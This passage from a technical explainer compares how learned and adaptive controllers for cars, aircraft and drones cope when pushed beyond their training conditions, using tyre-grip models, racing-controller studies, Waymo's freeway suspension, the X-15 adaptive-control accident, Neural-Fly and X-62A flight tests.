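Cars are easier to test at their limits than tokamaks. A developer can drive a car to the edge of its grip on a closed track many times a day, and a spin there usually does little damage. Most of the learned systems for cars are controllers, or vehicle models that a controller uses for planning, so they provide evidence about control that tokamak alarms cannot.

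### How a tyre runs out of grip

A rolling tyre pushes a car sideways only when the tyre points in a slightly different direction from its direction of travel. The angle between these directions is called the slip angle. At small slip angles, the sideways force grows almost in proportion to the angle. As the angle increases further, the force levels off, reaches a peak and then falls.

A bend of radius R taken at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R. On a 50-metre bend, 10 m/s requires 2 m/s². Doubling the speed to 20 m/s requires 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. The next table uses a simple version of the Pacejka formula, a standard empirical tyre model:

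a = P · sin(1.5 · arctan(1.35α/P))

Here a is the sideways acceleration, α is the slip angle in degrees (the same for all four tyres), and P is the maximum sideways acceleration the road allows, set at 9 m/s² for a dry road and 6 m/s² for a wet one. The linear model is the straight line a developer would fit to data from driving at 10 m/s.

| Slip angle | Linear model (m/s²) | Dry road (m/s²) | Wet road (m/s²) |
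|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2° | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 4° | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 6° | 12.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 8° | 16.0 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 12° | 24.0 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 20° | 40.0 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

At 20 m/s, a controller using the linear model steers for a slip angle of 4° and gets too little force on either road. Suppose it then adds half a degree for every 1 m/s² of missing acceleration, as the model implies. On the dry road, the slip angle settles at about 6°, which gives enough force. On the wet road, no angle gives enough force, so each correction adds about another degree. The fourth correction takes the tyres past 7.7°, where their force peaks, and more steering then reduces the force. This corresponds to the actuator strength b in the earlier loop example falling to zero and then turning negative.

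The car has to slow down instead. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) gives the highest speed in a bend as √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. The product μg is P in the table, so the limit is 21.2 m/s on the dry road and 17.3 m/s on the wet one. Gentle driving does not reveal the difference, because the two roads give the same force at 1°.

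Braking uses the same friction as cornering. A car cornering at 8 m/s² on the dry road has √(9² − 8²), or about 4 m/s², left for braking, and at the limit it has none. Slowing from 20 to 17.3 m/s on the wet road takes about 8 metres at full braking, but the car has to brake before the bend.

### Learning from ice and grass

In 2019, Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford trained a neural network to predict a car's motion from its recent movements and control inputs. Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019) describes the training data as 200,000 trajectories from a physics model and real driving on a dry Californian racetrack and an icy track near the Arctic Circle. On the racetrack, the car performed about as well with the network as with a physics-based controller, although the network had no explicit information about friction.

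In simulated tests the network did better than the physics model on both high and low friction, and did particularly well when a scenario mixed them. The physics model did worst on the mixed data, where it used an average set of parameters, according to Spielberg's slides, *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry* (2022). A later version of the controller kept a car within 20 centimetres of its path while racing on ice, at higher speeds and with more varied friction. The test was demanding, but the network had trained on slippery roads. The Stanford team stressed that the network did poorly in conditions it had not been trained on.

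Building physical knowledge into a model reduces the data it needs. UT Austin's *Our ICRA 2023 outstanding paper award finalist highlighted by IEEE Spectrum Weekly* (2023) describes a learned tyre model for autonomous drifting whose form satisfied physical assumptions about how tyres behave. The model needed less than three minutes of driving data from a customised Toyota Supra.

In *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains*, Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, OptCar, on a one-fifth-scale truck. They first trained it on simulations of many vehicles, then fine-tuned it on about five minutes of real driving on each of road, gravel, grass and mulch. The model also receives a summary of the last five seconds of driving, which captures how the vehicle is currently responding, much like the latent context in the DIII-D controller. The controller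 uses the model to simulate 600 sequences of actions, averages them with more weight on the better ones, applies the first action of the averaged sequence and plans again.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same network on 30 minutes of road driving alone. The table shows the average distance from a figure-of-eight path.

| Surface | Training surfaces | 2 m/s | 4 m/s | 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
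| Road | Road only | 1.2 cm | 2.0 cm | 9.3 cm |
| Road | Four surfaces | 1.6 cm | 2.6 cm | 10.6 cm |
| Sloping wet grass | Road only | 1.3 cm | 14.6 cm | 114.9 cm |
| Sloping wet grass | Four surfaces | 1.2 cm | 4.4 cm | 62.5 cm |

At 2 m/s on wet grass, the road-only model appeared as accurate as the other model. At 4 m/s its error was more than three times as large, so a test at low speed would not have revealed the difference. OptCar's error on grass grew about fiftyfold between 2 and 6 m/s, even though its real training data included both grass and manoeuvres at 6 m/s. The experiment therefore shows that data from demanding conditions are useful, but not that a model can do without them.

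Part of OptCar's accuracy came from simulated data. For each surface, Rana and colleagues fitted a simple physics model to the real driving and used it to simulate sharp manoeuvres at up to 8 m/s, where the tyres slip heavily. Adding these simulations cut the error at 6 m/s by 17 to 46% compared with fine-tuning on real data alone. The gain from simulated disruptions for J-TEXT was much less certain. A truck simulator is easier to calibrate than a disruption simulator, because its developers can measure the truck's response on a given surface before they simulate harder driving there.

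### Driving faster than the data

*Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) provides the clearest test of driving beyond the training speeds. Its controller stores recordings of past driving rather than training a network. It predicts the next second by blending recordings that resemble the car's recent motion and planned path. The method favours blends that need only small weights, and therefore recordings that already fit.

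Driving was recorded in simulation at friction coefficients of 0.5 and 1.1, and new driving was then predicted at each level. The table gives the median error in predicted position over the next second.

| Recordings used | Error at friction 0.5 | Error at friction 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same friction | 12.7 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Both levels | 18.8 cm | 24.6 cm |
| Other friction only | 42.5 cm | 51.7 cm |

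Pooling the recordings from different surfaces recovered most of the accuracy without any estimate of friction, but the controller still failed when it had to drive faster than in the recordings. On a simulated Nürburgring, a track absent from the data, it typically stayed within 8.8 centimetres of the path while the speed was capped at 20 m/s. Without the cap, 68% of the planned speeds were above any in the recordings, and the controller could not complete the task, even though the friction was still within the recorded range.

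The direction of the error also matters, because data that overstate the grip can reduce control of the car, while data that understate it make the car slower. On real one-eighteenth-scale cars with slippery tyres, using recordings from grippy tyres doubled the typical distance from the path, from 1.5 to 3.0 centimetres. When a car with grippy tyres used recordings from slippery ones, it followed the path slightly more closely than with matching recordings, but lapped about 5% more slowly.

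An exception to this pattern occurred in the simulated low-friction zone, where the controller with the wrong recordings made the worst predictions but stayed closest to the path. All the controllers tended to cut the sharp corners, but this one wrongly predicted that the car would move further inside, so it cut them less. The two errors partly cancelled out, but they might not do so at another corner.

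### Better predictions and slower laps

In *Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing*, Jank, Piccinini and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between prediction and control in a detailed simulation of a full-size race car. They compared four ways of choosing the steering angle for a desired sideways acceleration: two neural networks, a hand-tuned formula that treats the extra steering needed as proportional to acceleration, and a fitted curve with a cubic term. The fitted curve allows the steering requirement to change nonlinearly as the tyres approach their limit and to vary with speed.

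The researchers trained the models on 26 laps driven with the hand-tuned formula, then raised the limits on acceleration until the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from its path.

| Steering method | Prediction error compared with hand-tuned formula | Best lap | Order of failure as limits rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 17% lower | 57.7 s | Last |
| Hand-tuned formula | — | 57.9 s | Third |
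| Recurrent network | 40% lower | 58.2 s | Second |
| Network structured by vehicle physics | 39% lower | 58.2 s | First |

The networks predicted the steering in recorded driving best but failed soonest. Jank and colleagues trace this to braking before corners. In this phase, the two simpler methods command more steering than the recorded driving used, so the car turns in early and cuts the corner, which makes the bend gentler and leaves more room on the outside. The networks correctly command less, so the car turns in later. However, the rest of the racing software plans with simplified physics, and the simpler methods' error happens to compensate for that simplification.

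Four rounds of retraining the networks on laps they had driven themselves, as in DAgger, improved their lap times by only 0.15 seconds, and they remained slower than the fitted curve. Because the training laps already included progressively higher acceleration limits, this result is weaker evidence about moving to a new regime than about choosing a controller by its accuracy on recorded data.

### Four controllers under 125 combinations

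Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, examined failures at the edge of a learned controller's training range. The study simulated a car at a fixed 15 m/s and compared four steering controllers:

- PID, a standard rule that responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change
- model predictive control (MPC), which uses a physics model to plan 15 steps ahead
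- soft actor-critic (SAC), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning
- a hybrid that takes about 92% of its steering command from SAC and 8% from MPC

Each run started with the car up to 0.4 metres to either side of its path and pointing up to 0.10 radians (5.7°) away from the path's direction. Five positions and five angles made 25 starting conditions, which Tatari combined with five versions of SAC, each trained from a different random seed, for 125 combinations. A run counted as divergent if the car strayed more than a metre from the path within 20 seconds.

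| Controller | Divergent runs | Average tracking error in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0 of 125 | 3.2 cm |
| MPC | 0 of 125 | 2.8 cm |
| SAC | 3 of 125 | 1.8 cm |
| Hybrid | 3 of 125 | 1.8 cm |

SAC and the hybrid diverged on the same three combinations of seed and starting state. With seed 3, both diverged from +0.4 metres with +0.10 radians and from −0.4 metres with −0.10 radians. With seed 4, they diverged only from −0.4 metres with −0.10 radians. PID and MPC do not depend on the seed, so their 125 results are 25 different runs, each repeated five times.

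Failures were more common at these corners of the range than the overall rate of 2.4% suggests. When both errors have the same sign, the car starts far from the path and is moving sideways away from it at about 1.5 m/s. Across the five seeds, three of the ten such extreme starts ended in divergence. These starts were rare in training because they were at the edge of the training range. Only about two in 500 randomly chosen training runs would start within 0.05 metres and 0.0125 radians of any one corner.

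The hybrid controller could not prevent the failures because SAC was steering as hard as possible in the wrong direction. With a steering limit of 0.4 radians, MPC's 8% share of the steering command could contribute at most 0.031 radians against SAC's 0.369. Tatari had chosen the shares using an easy starting condition, where giving SAC more weight always improved the score. The paper proposes shifting control to MPC when a monitor detects unfamiliar conditions, but this would need a separate test.

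The simulated tyres never saturate, so this experiment did not test driving at the limit of grip. In the model, steering at the 0.4-radian limit initially accelerates the car sideways at 40 m/s², more than four times what the dry road in the earlier table allows. If a controller recovers in simulation by steering this hard, the same command might make a real car slide off the road. The zero failures of PID and MPC are therefore no evidence that either would be safe at the limit of grip on a real road.

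### Which remedies work for cars

Physical scaling is simpler for a car than for a plasma, because v²/(μgR) is the share of the available grip that a bend uses. On the dry 50-metre bend, it is 22% at 10 m/s and 89% at 20 m/s. If the same bend were slippery enough to limit cornering acceleration to 2.25 m/s², it would also be 89% at 10 m/s. Slow driving on snow can therefore provide some of the data that fast driving on asphalt would, at much less risk. The match is incomplete, because the slow car leans less, shifts less weight to its outer wheels and meets less air resistance.

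To use the ratio, a controller also needs a value for the friction, which it can infer only while the tyres are working hard. Beerwerth and colleagues calculated the friction implied by their pooled predictions on the parts of the track where friction mattered most. It was 0.77 where the true value was 0.5, and 0.96 where the true value was 1.1, so the estimates differed in the right direction but by too little. On straights, the predictions for the two surfaces were too similar to reveal the friction.

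Friction can also change faster than a model can adapt. A car at 20 m/s crosses a 10-metre patch of ice in half a second. OptCar's five-second summary would still mostly describe the previous surface, and overnight retraining would come too late. A shorter history lets a model respond sooner but gives it less evidence. Beerwerth and colleagues used half a second of recent motion on their simulated track, and their pooled predictions still lost the most accuracy where friction changed and where the car entered corners. Tatari suggests using warnings from vehicles ahead, which could arrive before the car reaches the ice.

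The largest advantage road vehicles have over fusion is that developers can safely collect high-performance data on a test track. They can also approach the limit of grip in steps. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026), a controller starts by driving cautiously and widens its permitted range of handling as it completes laps. Its only goal is faster progress, but it begins to sustain drifts as the rear tyres near saturation. The method worked in real-time simulation, including with different tyre models and noisy measurements.

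*Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes gradually raising the acceleration limits for a full-size Dallara race car at Abu Dhabi's Yas Marina circuit, with a stability controller to correct the car as it nears them. The team ended a test of acceleration and braking as soon as a tyre began to lock or spin.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

A car can also enter a new operating domain without approaching the limit of its tyres' grip. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo launched freeway rides in its driverless taxis in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, its second halt of the year over freeway safety, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California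 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Two incidents preceded the ban, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said its recent encounters with freeway construction zones involved no injuries or collisions. The department called repeated incursions into active construction zones, where workers were present, "an imminent hazard to public safety".

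These reports do not show a failure of vehicle dynamics learned at low speed. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had recalled all 3,871 robotaxis that used its fifth-generation driving system over similar behaviour. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars failed to recognise construction zones, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Neither cause involves how the car responds to steering or braking. The November incidents may have had other causes, but nothing reported about them suggests that the tyres were involved.

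Ordinary freeway driving also demands little grip. A car going round a 1,000-metre-radius bend at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs a sideways acceleration of only 0.9 m/s², less than half of what the 50-metre bend requires at 10 m/s. The higher speed mainly reduces the time to recognise a situation and act. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this problem for a policy trained on urban streets and tested at up to 90 km/h with a forward view of 96 metres. Two cars approaching each other, each at 90 km/h, would close that distance in 1.9 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h.

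To teach a car what a line of cones or a slow patrol car means, developers need examples of road closures and traffic stops. They also need a driving policy that gives these situations the right priority. More test-track data on tyre grip would not teach this. Waymo said it was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over when the system misinterprets a situation on the road.

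## Aircraft and drones at higher speeds and in stronger wind

For a car on a freeway, higher speed mainly shortens the time to react. For an aircraft, it also changes how strongly the machine responds to each command. Aircraft steer by turning surfaces such as ailerons and rudders in the airflow, and the force on a surface is proportional to the dynamic pressure:

dynamic pressure = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the aircraft's speed through it. Doubling the speed quadruples the force from a given movement of a surface, before other effects such as the compression of the air or the twisting of the wing. The table compares the force in five flight conditions with the force in the first row.

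| Altitude | Air density | Speed | Dynamic pressure | Relative force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 1.23 kg/m³ | 100 m/s | 6.1 kPa | 1 |
| Sea level | 1.23 kg/m³ | 200 m/s | 24.5 kPa | 4 |
| Sea level | 1.23 kg/m³ | 250 m/s | 38.3 kPa | 6.3 |
| 12 km | 0.31 kg/m³ | 200 m/s | 6.2 kPa | 1 |
| 12 km | 0.31 kg/m³ | 250 m/s | 9.8 kPa | 1.6 |

The air at an altitude of 12 kilometres is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so a given aileron movement at 200 m/s at that altitude produces about the same force as at 100 m/s near the ground. Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a controller's training data cover a flight condition.

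A controller's effective gain rises with dynamic pressure, even if its software doesn't change. Suppose each degree of aileron produces a roll acceleration of L degrees per second squared, and the controller applies k degrees of opposing aileron for each degree per second of unwanted roll. The effective gain is kL, the rate at which the roll dies away if the controller acts instantly. With k = 0.5 and L = 4, it is 2 per second. Doubling the airspeed quadruples the dynamic pressure, which raises L to 16 and the effective gain to 8 per second.

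If the sensors, computer and actuators together delay the response by 0.2 seconds, this loop becomes unstable when its effective gain exceeds π/(2 × 0.2), or about 7.9. The controller is therefore stable at the lower speed but unstable at the higher one. Dividing k by four restores the original effective gain, and gain scheduling based on measured dynamic pressure makes this correction.

### A self-adjusting controller on the X-15

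The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Its flights took it out of nearly all the atmosphere and back, so its dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to about 90 kilopascals, more than twice the highest value in the table. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains without measuring dynamic pressure. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked:

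1. A simple reference model calculated the ideal response to the pilot's stick.
2. The system moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference between the ideal and actual rotation of the aircraft.
3. It raised the gain of this correction until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability.
4. If the oscillation exceeded a preset size, it lowered the gain.

As the aircraft descended into thicker air, its control surfaces became more effective. The oscillation should then have grown and caused the system to reduce the gain. In the roll example, this adjustment would keep kL just below 7.9 without anyone having to know L.

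The system flew 65 times. At low dynamic pressure, pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, and they rated the two systems about equally in other conditions. In a simulator, it also kept the aircraft flyable after engineers changed the aircraft's stability so much that a pilot could not control it unaided.

But NASA found that the gain was not near its critical value most of the time. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could push it too low. It could also stay too high, because slack in the mechanical controls hid the small oscillations the system relied on. Staying too high was the worst problem during re-entry, when the gain started at its maximum and had to fall quickly. At high altitude, air density roughly doubles with every 5 kilometres of descent, so the control forces on an aircraft falling at 1 kilometre per second double in about five seconds.

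Large commands caused a similar error. They saturated the electronics, which masked the oscillation, so the system raised the gain when it should have lowered it. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch correction used all the available movement of the tail surfaces.

### The accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when this X-15 broke up in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving an adaptive flight control system. The following timeline comes from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr).

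| Time after release from the B-52 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in an experiment's motor begins to disturb the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 2:21 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:44 | The aircraft peaks at about 80 km |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
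| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The adaptive system begins to oscillate at the control surfaces' maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The emergency began outside the adaptive system. Barshi and colleagues blame management for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the problem. The ground team saw erratic data from the first minute but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the emergency would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission. Adams's main attitude display also had two modes, and he seems to have reacted to one as if it were the other.

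The adaptive system contributed to the loss of the aircraft in two ways. Its gain helped determine when the steering rockets switched on, so electrical noise that disturbed the gain could also interrupt the rockets, and Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance. After the aircraft came out of the spin, the system drove the control surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The 1971 report puts more weight on the loss of damping, which let the aircraft's own motions continue until they exceeded its structural limits.

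Adams apparently forgot to disengage the adaptive system when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillations. A fallback is of little use if a pilot under extreme workload has to remember a separate step to activate it.

Engineers wrote the rule that adjusted the MH-96's gains, and the controller had no training data, so the accident is not evidence that a neural network fails outside its training range. It is an early warning about any controller that infers its regime from feedback, because saturation or noise can corrupt that feedback when accurate feedback matters most. Engineers did not abandon the idea. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15's.

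### Neural-Fly in winds stronger than its training data

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, combined adaptive control with a learned network. They wanted a 2.6-kilogram drone with four rotors to follow a path precisely in wind it had not met before. Their controller estimates the force of the wind as

f = φ(x) · a

where x describes the drone's velocity, tilt and motor commands. The network φ turns x into a small set of features, and the coefficients a determine how much each feature contributes. The network stays fixed in flight, while the coefficients change 50 times a second.

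For training, the drone flew for two minutes in each of six constant winds, from zero to 6.1 m/s. Adversarial training, as in Ganin and colleagues' method, made the features independent of the wind, but Neural-Fly keeps the information about the wind in the coefficients, which the controller can correct in flight.

The correction uses the drone's distance from its path and the error in the predicted force. Suppose a single feature equals 0.5 and its coefficient is 2, so the predicted force is 1 newton. If the drone's motion implies a force of 4 newtons, the coefficient has to rise towards 8. Adjusting the coefficients can work far outside the training range if stronger wind only makes familiar forces larger, but no choice of coefficients will fully describe a new kind of force that φ does not represent.

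O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone along a figure-of-eight path in a wind tunnel, completing six laps in each wind. The table gives the drone's average distance from the path in centimetres. Only the first two winds are within the training range.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
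| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

L1 and INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamics inversion) are adaptive methods that estimate the unexplained force directly, without learned features.

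Neural-Fly was the most accurate controller in every wind, including one at twice the highest training speed, where dynamic pressure is about four times as high. But its advantage over INDI shrank as the constant wind grew stronger, from 37% lower error at 4.2 m/s to 14% lower at 12.1 m/s. The learned features therefore still helped outside the training range, but less than inside it.

Neural-Fly did better in the varying wind, where its error was 33% lower than INDI's. The other adaptive methods respond only after a change in force appears in their measurements, and O'Connell and colleagues attribute much of those methods' error to this lag. Neural-Fly can predict part of the change from the drone's own motion.

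The version trained on a different drone, which weighed about half as much, was almost as accurate. Data from another machine were therefore more useful here than in most of the tokamak experiments, probably because the two drones experience similar aerodynamic forces and the coefficients can correct for differences in scale.

O'Connell and colleagues also proved that the controller remains stable without "persistent excitation", the constant, varied movement that many adaptive controllers need to keep their estimates accurate. The X-15's gains, for example, could drift too high when the aircraft moved too little. The drone flew the same modest path in every wind, so the experiment tested stronger wind but not faster flight.

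### A drone that raises its own speed

In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a drone started with a cautious policy and raised its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight. If a drone follows the same path 3.65 times as fast, its accelerations rise about thirteenfold.

The system repeats four steps:

1. Fly the current policy and record the motion.
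2. Train a small network to correct the errors of a simple physics model, using the latest recordings.
3. Improve the policy in short simulations that start from states the real drone has just visited.
4. Adjust the speed of the planned path according to the expected tracking error.

The last step uses a number α that stretches or compresses the timing of the path. Halving α halves the lap time, which doubles every speed and quadruples every acceleration. The system chooses α to reduce

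λ₁α + λ₂ Σ Ψ(E − E_max)

where E is the predicted distance from the path, including errors in velocity and tilt, and E_max is its limit. The function Ψ is close to zero while E is well below the limit and rises steadily above it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between speed and accuracy. While the drone follows its path closely, the first term pushes it to fly faster. When the predicted error gets too large, the second term slows it down.

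A simulated test in a 5 m/s wind shows the benefit of linking speed to accuracy. With the learned correction, the drone reached 6.8 m/s and stayed within its error limit of 0.35 metres, but without it the drone stopped accelerating at about 4.7 m/s. The poorer model made the drone slower, whereas the frozen network in Lippi's oscillator had to follow the larger movement regardless of its accuracy and often diverged.

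The system also adapted when Ren and colleagues added 60 grams to the 192-gram drone and clipped its propellers. Its tracking error rose sharply, then fell after one model update. The drone could then speed up again, though to a lower maximum speed.

However, the error limit is only a penalty, so the drone can exceed it. The system uses the latest flight to predict the effect of a small increase in speed, so it could miss a sudden loss of control just above the speed already flown. The experiment did not test this because the drone first reached a software limit of 6 radians per second on its commanded rotation rate. Its figure-of-eight lap took 2.60 seconds, while calculations gave a minimum of 2.24 seconds with that limit and 2.02 without it. The tests also relied on an accurate motion-capture system and a powerful computer on the ground. Each update took about nine seconds, which is too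 slow to respond to a gust.

Drone racing provides less direct evidence. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a policy that raced on real tracks it had not trained on. It generalised 7.4 times better than earlier methods and flew about 38% faster. But a new track can require the same speeds and accelerations as the training tracks in a different order, so this comparison does not measure performance beyond the training speeds.

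### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified for testing flight software. In December 2022, learned agents from a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, flew it for the first time. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the algorithms moved from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights that month.

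Aerospace America describes how another group of agents qualified for live flights. Developers varied the simulated aircraft's dynamics during training and moved the best agents through simulators of low, medium and high fidelity. Test pilot students then watched the agents perform the planned manoeuvres in a simulator. After that, at least five of the agents flew the real aircraft. One developer hoped that the real aircraft's dynamics would fall within the simulated range. Only flight tests can confirm this, since the simulators may share omissions.

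The two people aboard during these flights took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and then handed over control. In the DARPA programme, engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. The agents practised defensive manoeuvres first, then flew both defensively and offensively against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

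More recent tests of the X-62A added missile evasion. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that a learned agent trained in simulation had flown evasive manoeuvres on the aircraft (Army Recognition, 2026). Test pilots were again aboard to disengage the agent if necessary (The Aviationist, 2026).

In April, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data (DefenseScoop, 2026). *AI Agent Flies Fighter Jet Using On-Board Sensors* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) describes a parallel programme that tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users.

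These flights show that learned agents can control a full-size fighter under supervision. They are weaker evidence about a change of regime, because counts of flights and intercepts do not measure how accuracy varies with speed or altitude. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. Frequent updates make the record harder to interpret, as they did for the disruption predictor on EAST. Safety pilots reduce the harm from a failure, but an aircraft without a crew would need another fallback.

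### Approval for a declared domain

Approval for routine use requires a clearer statement of the conditions in which a model should work. Machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole AI-based system should function and "operational design domain" for those in which its machine-learning component should function. Evidence that the component works applies only to the conditions its developer has declared.

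*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls these definitions central to "learning assurance", EASA's approach to certifying such systems. The paper proposes a method for writing them because developers lack detailed guidance.

Listing separate ranges for speed and altitude can be misleading because the ranges can include combinations that were never tested. Suppose a developer tests a controller at 100 m/s near sea level and at 250 m/s at 12 kilometres, then declares a domain of 100 to 250 m/s and 0 to 12 kilometres. That domain includes 250 m/s at sea level, where the dynamic pressure is about four times the highest value tested. Declaring a range of dynamic pressure as well would exclude this combination.

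EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems (AIN, 2025). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it gives general technical guidance in line with the European Union's AI Act, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply that guidance to specific areas of aviation. The first proposal is therefore a step towards approval rules, but does not itself approve learned flight controllers.

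A declared domain can stop an operator from planning a flight in unsuitable conditions, but the wind may exceed the limit during a flight. A drone approved for winds of up to 6 m/s may meet a gust of 12 m/s and still have to land. Its developer needs a monitor that detects the change and a fallback tested in stronger wind than the normal controller is approved for.

### Which fusion remedies work in flight

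Physical scaling carries over best because an aircraft can measure its dynamic pressure with standard air sensors, and the basic relation between that pressure and control force is well understood. Developers can therefore correct for much of the regime change before collecting new data. The correction becomes less reliable when the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, its wings bend, or its actuators saturate. A learned model may help with these effects, but it needs data from flights where they occur.

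Feature alignment is also more promising here than for disruption predictors, which have far fewer useful labels. Neural-Fly's developers could calculate the wind force at every moment, so 12 minutes of flight gave them 36,000 labelled measurements. They could check whether the aligned features still predicted the force in each wind.

A flight controller can also update during successful flights, because each deviation from the path provides information about the current regime. This makes rapid adaptation practical, as long as the updates do not treat sensor faults or saturation as changes in the aircraft.

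Gradual testing is also easier. Raising an aircraft's speed by 10% at a constant altitude raises the dynamic pressure by 21%, and eight of these steps more than double the speed. Pilots can repeat each step and return to a lower speed if the response differs from the prediction. A small drone allows even more repetition. At Ren and colleagues' best lap time, 59 laps would take about two and a half minutes. However, laps from one flight share the same battery and air conditions, so they provide less evidence than 59 separate flights.

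On some flights, engineers cannot pause between steps to update the controller. The X-15, for example, had to pass through a wide range of dynamic pressures every time it re-entered the atmosphere. Operators could begin with lower peak altitudes, but each flight still needed a controller that could adapt throughout the descent and a fallback that could take over in seconds.
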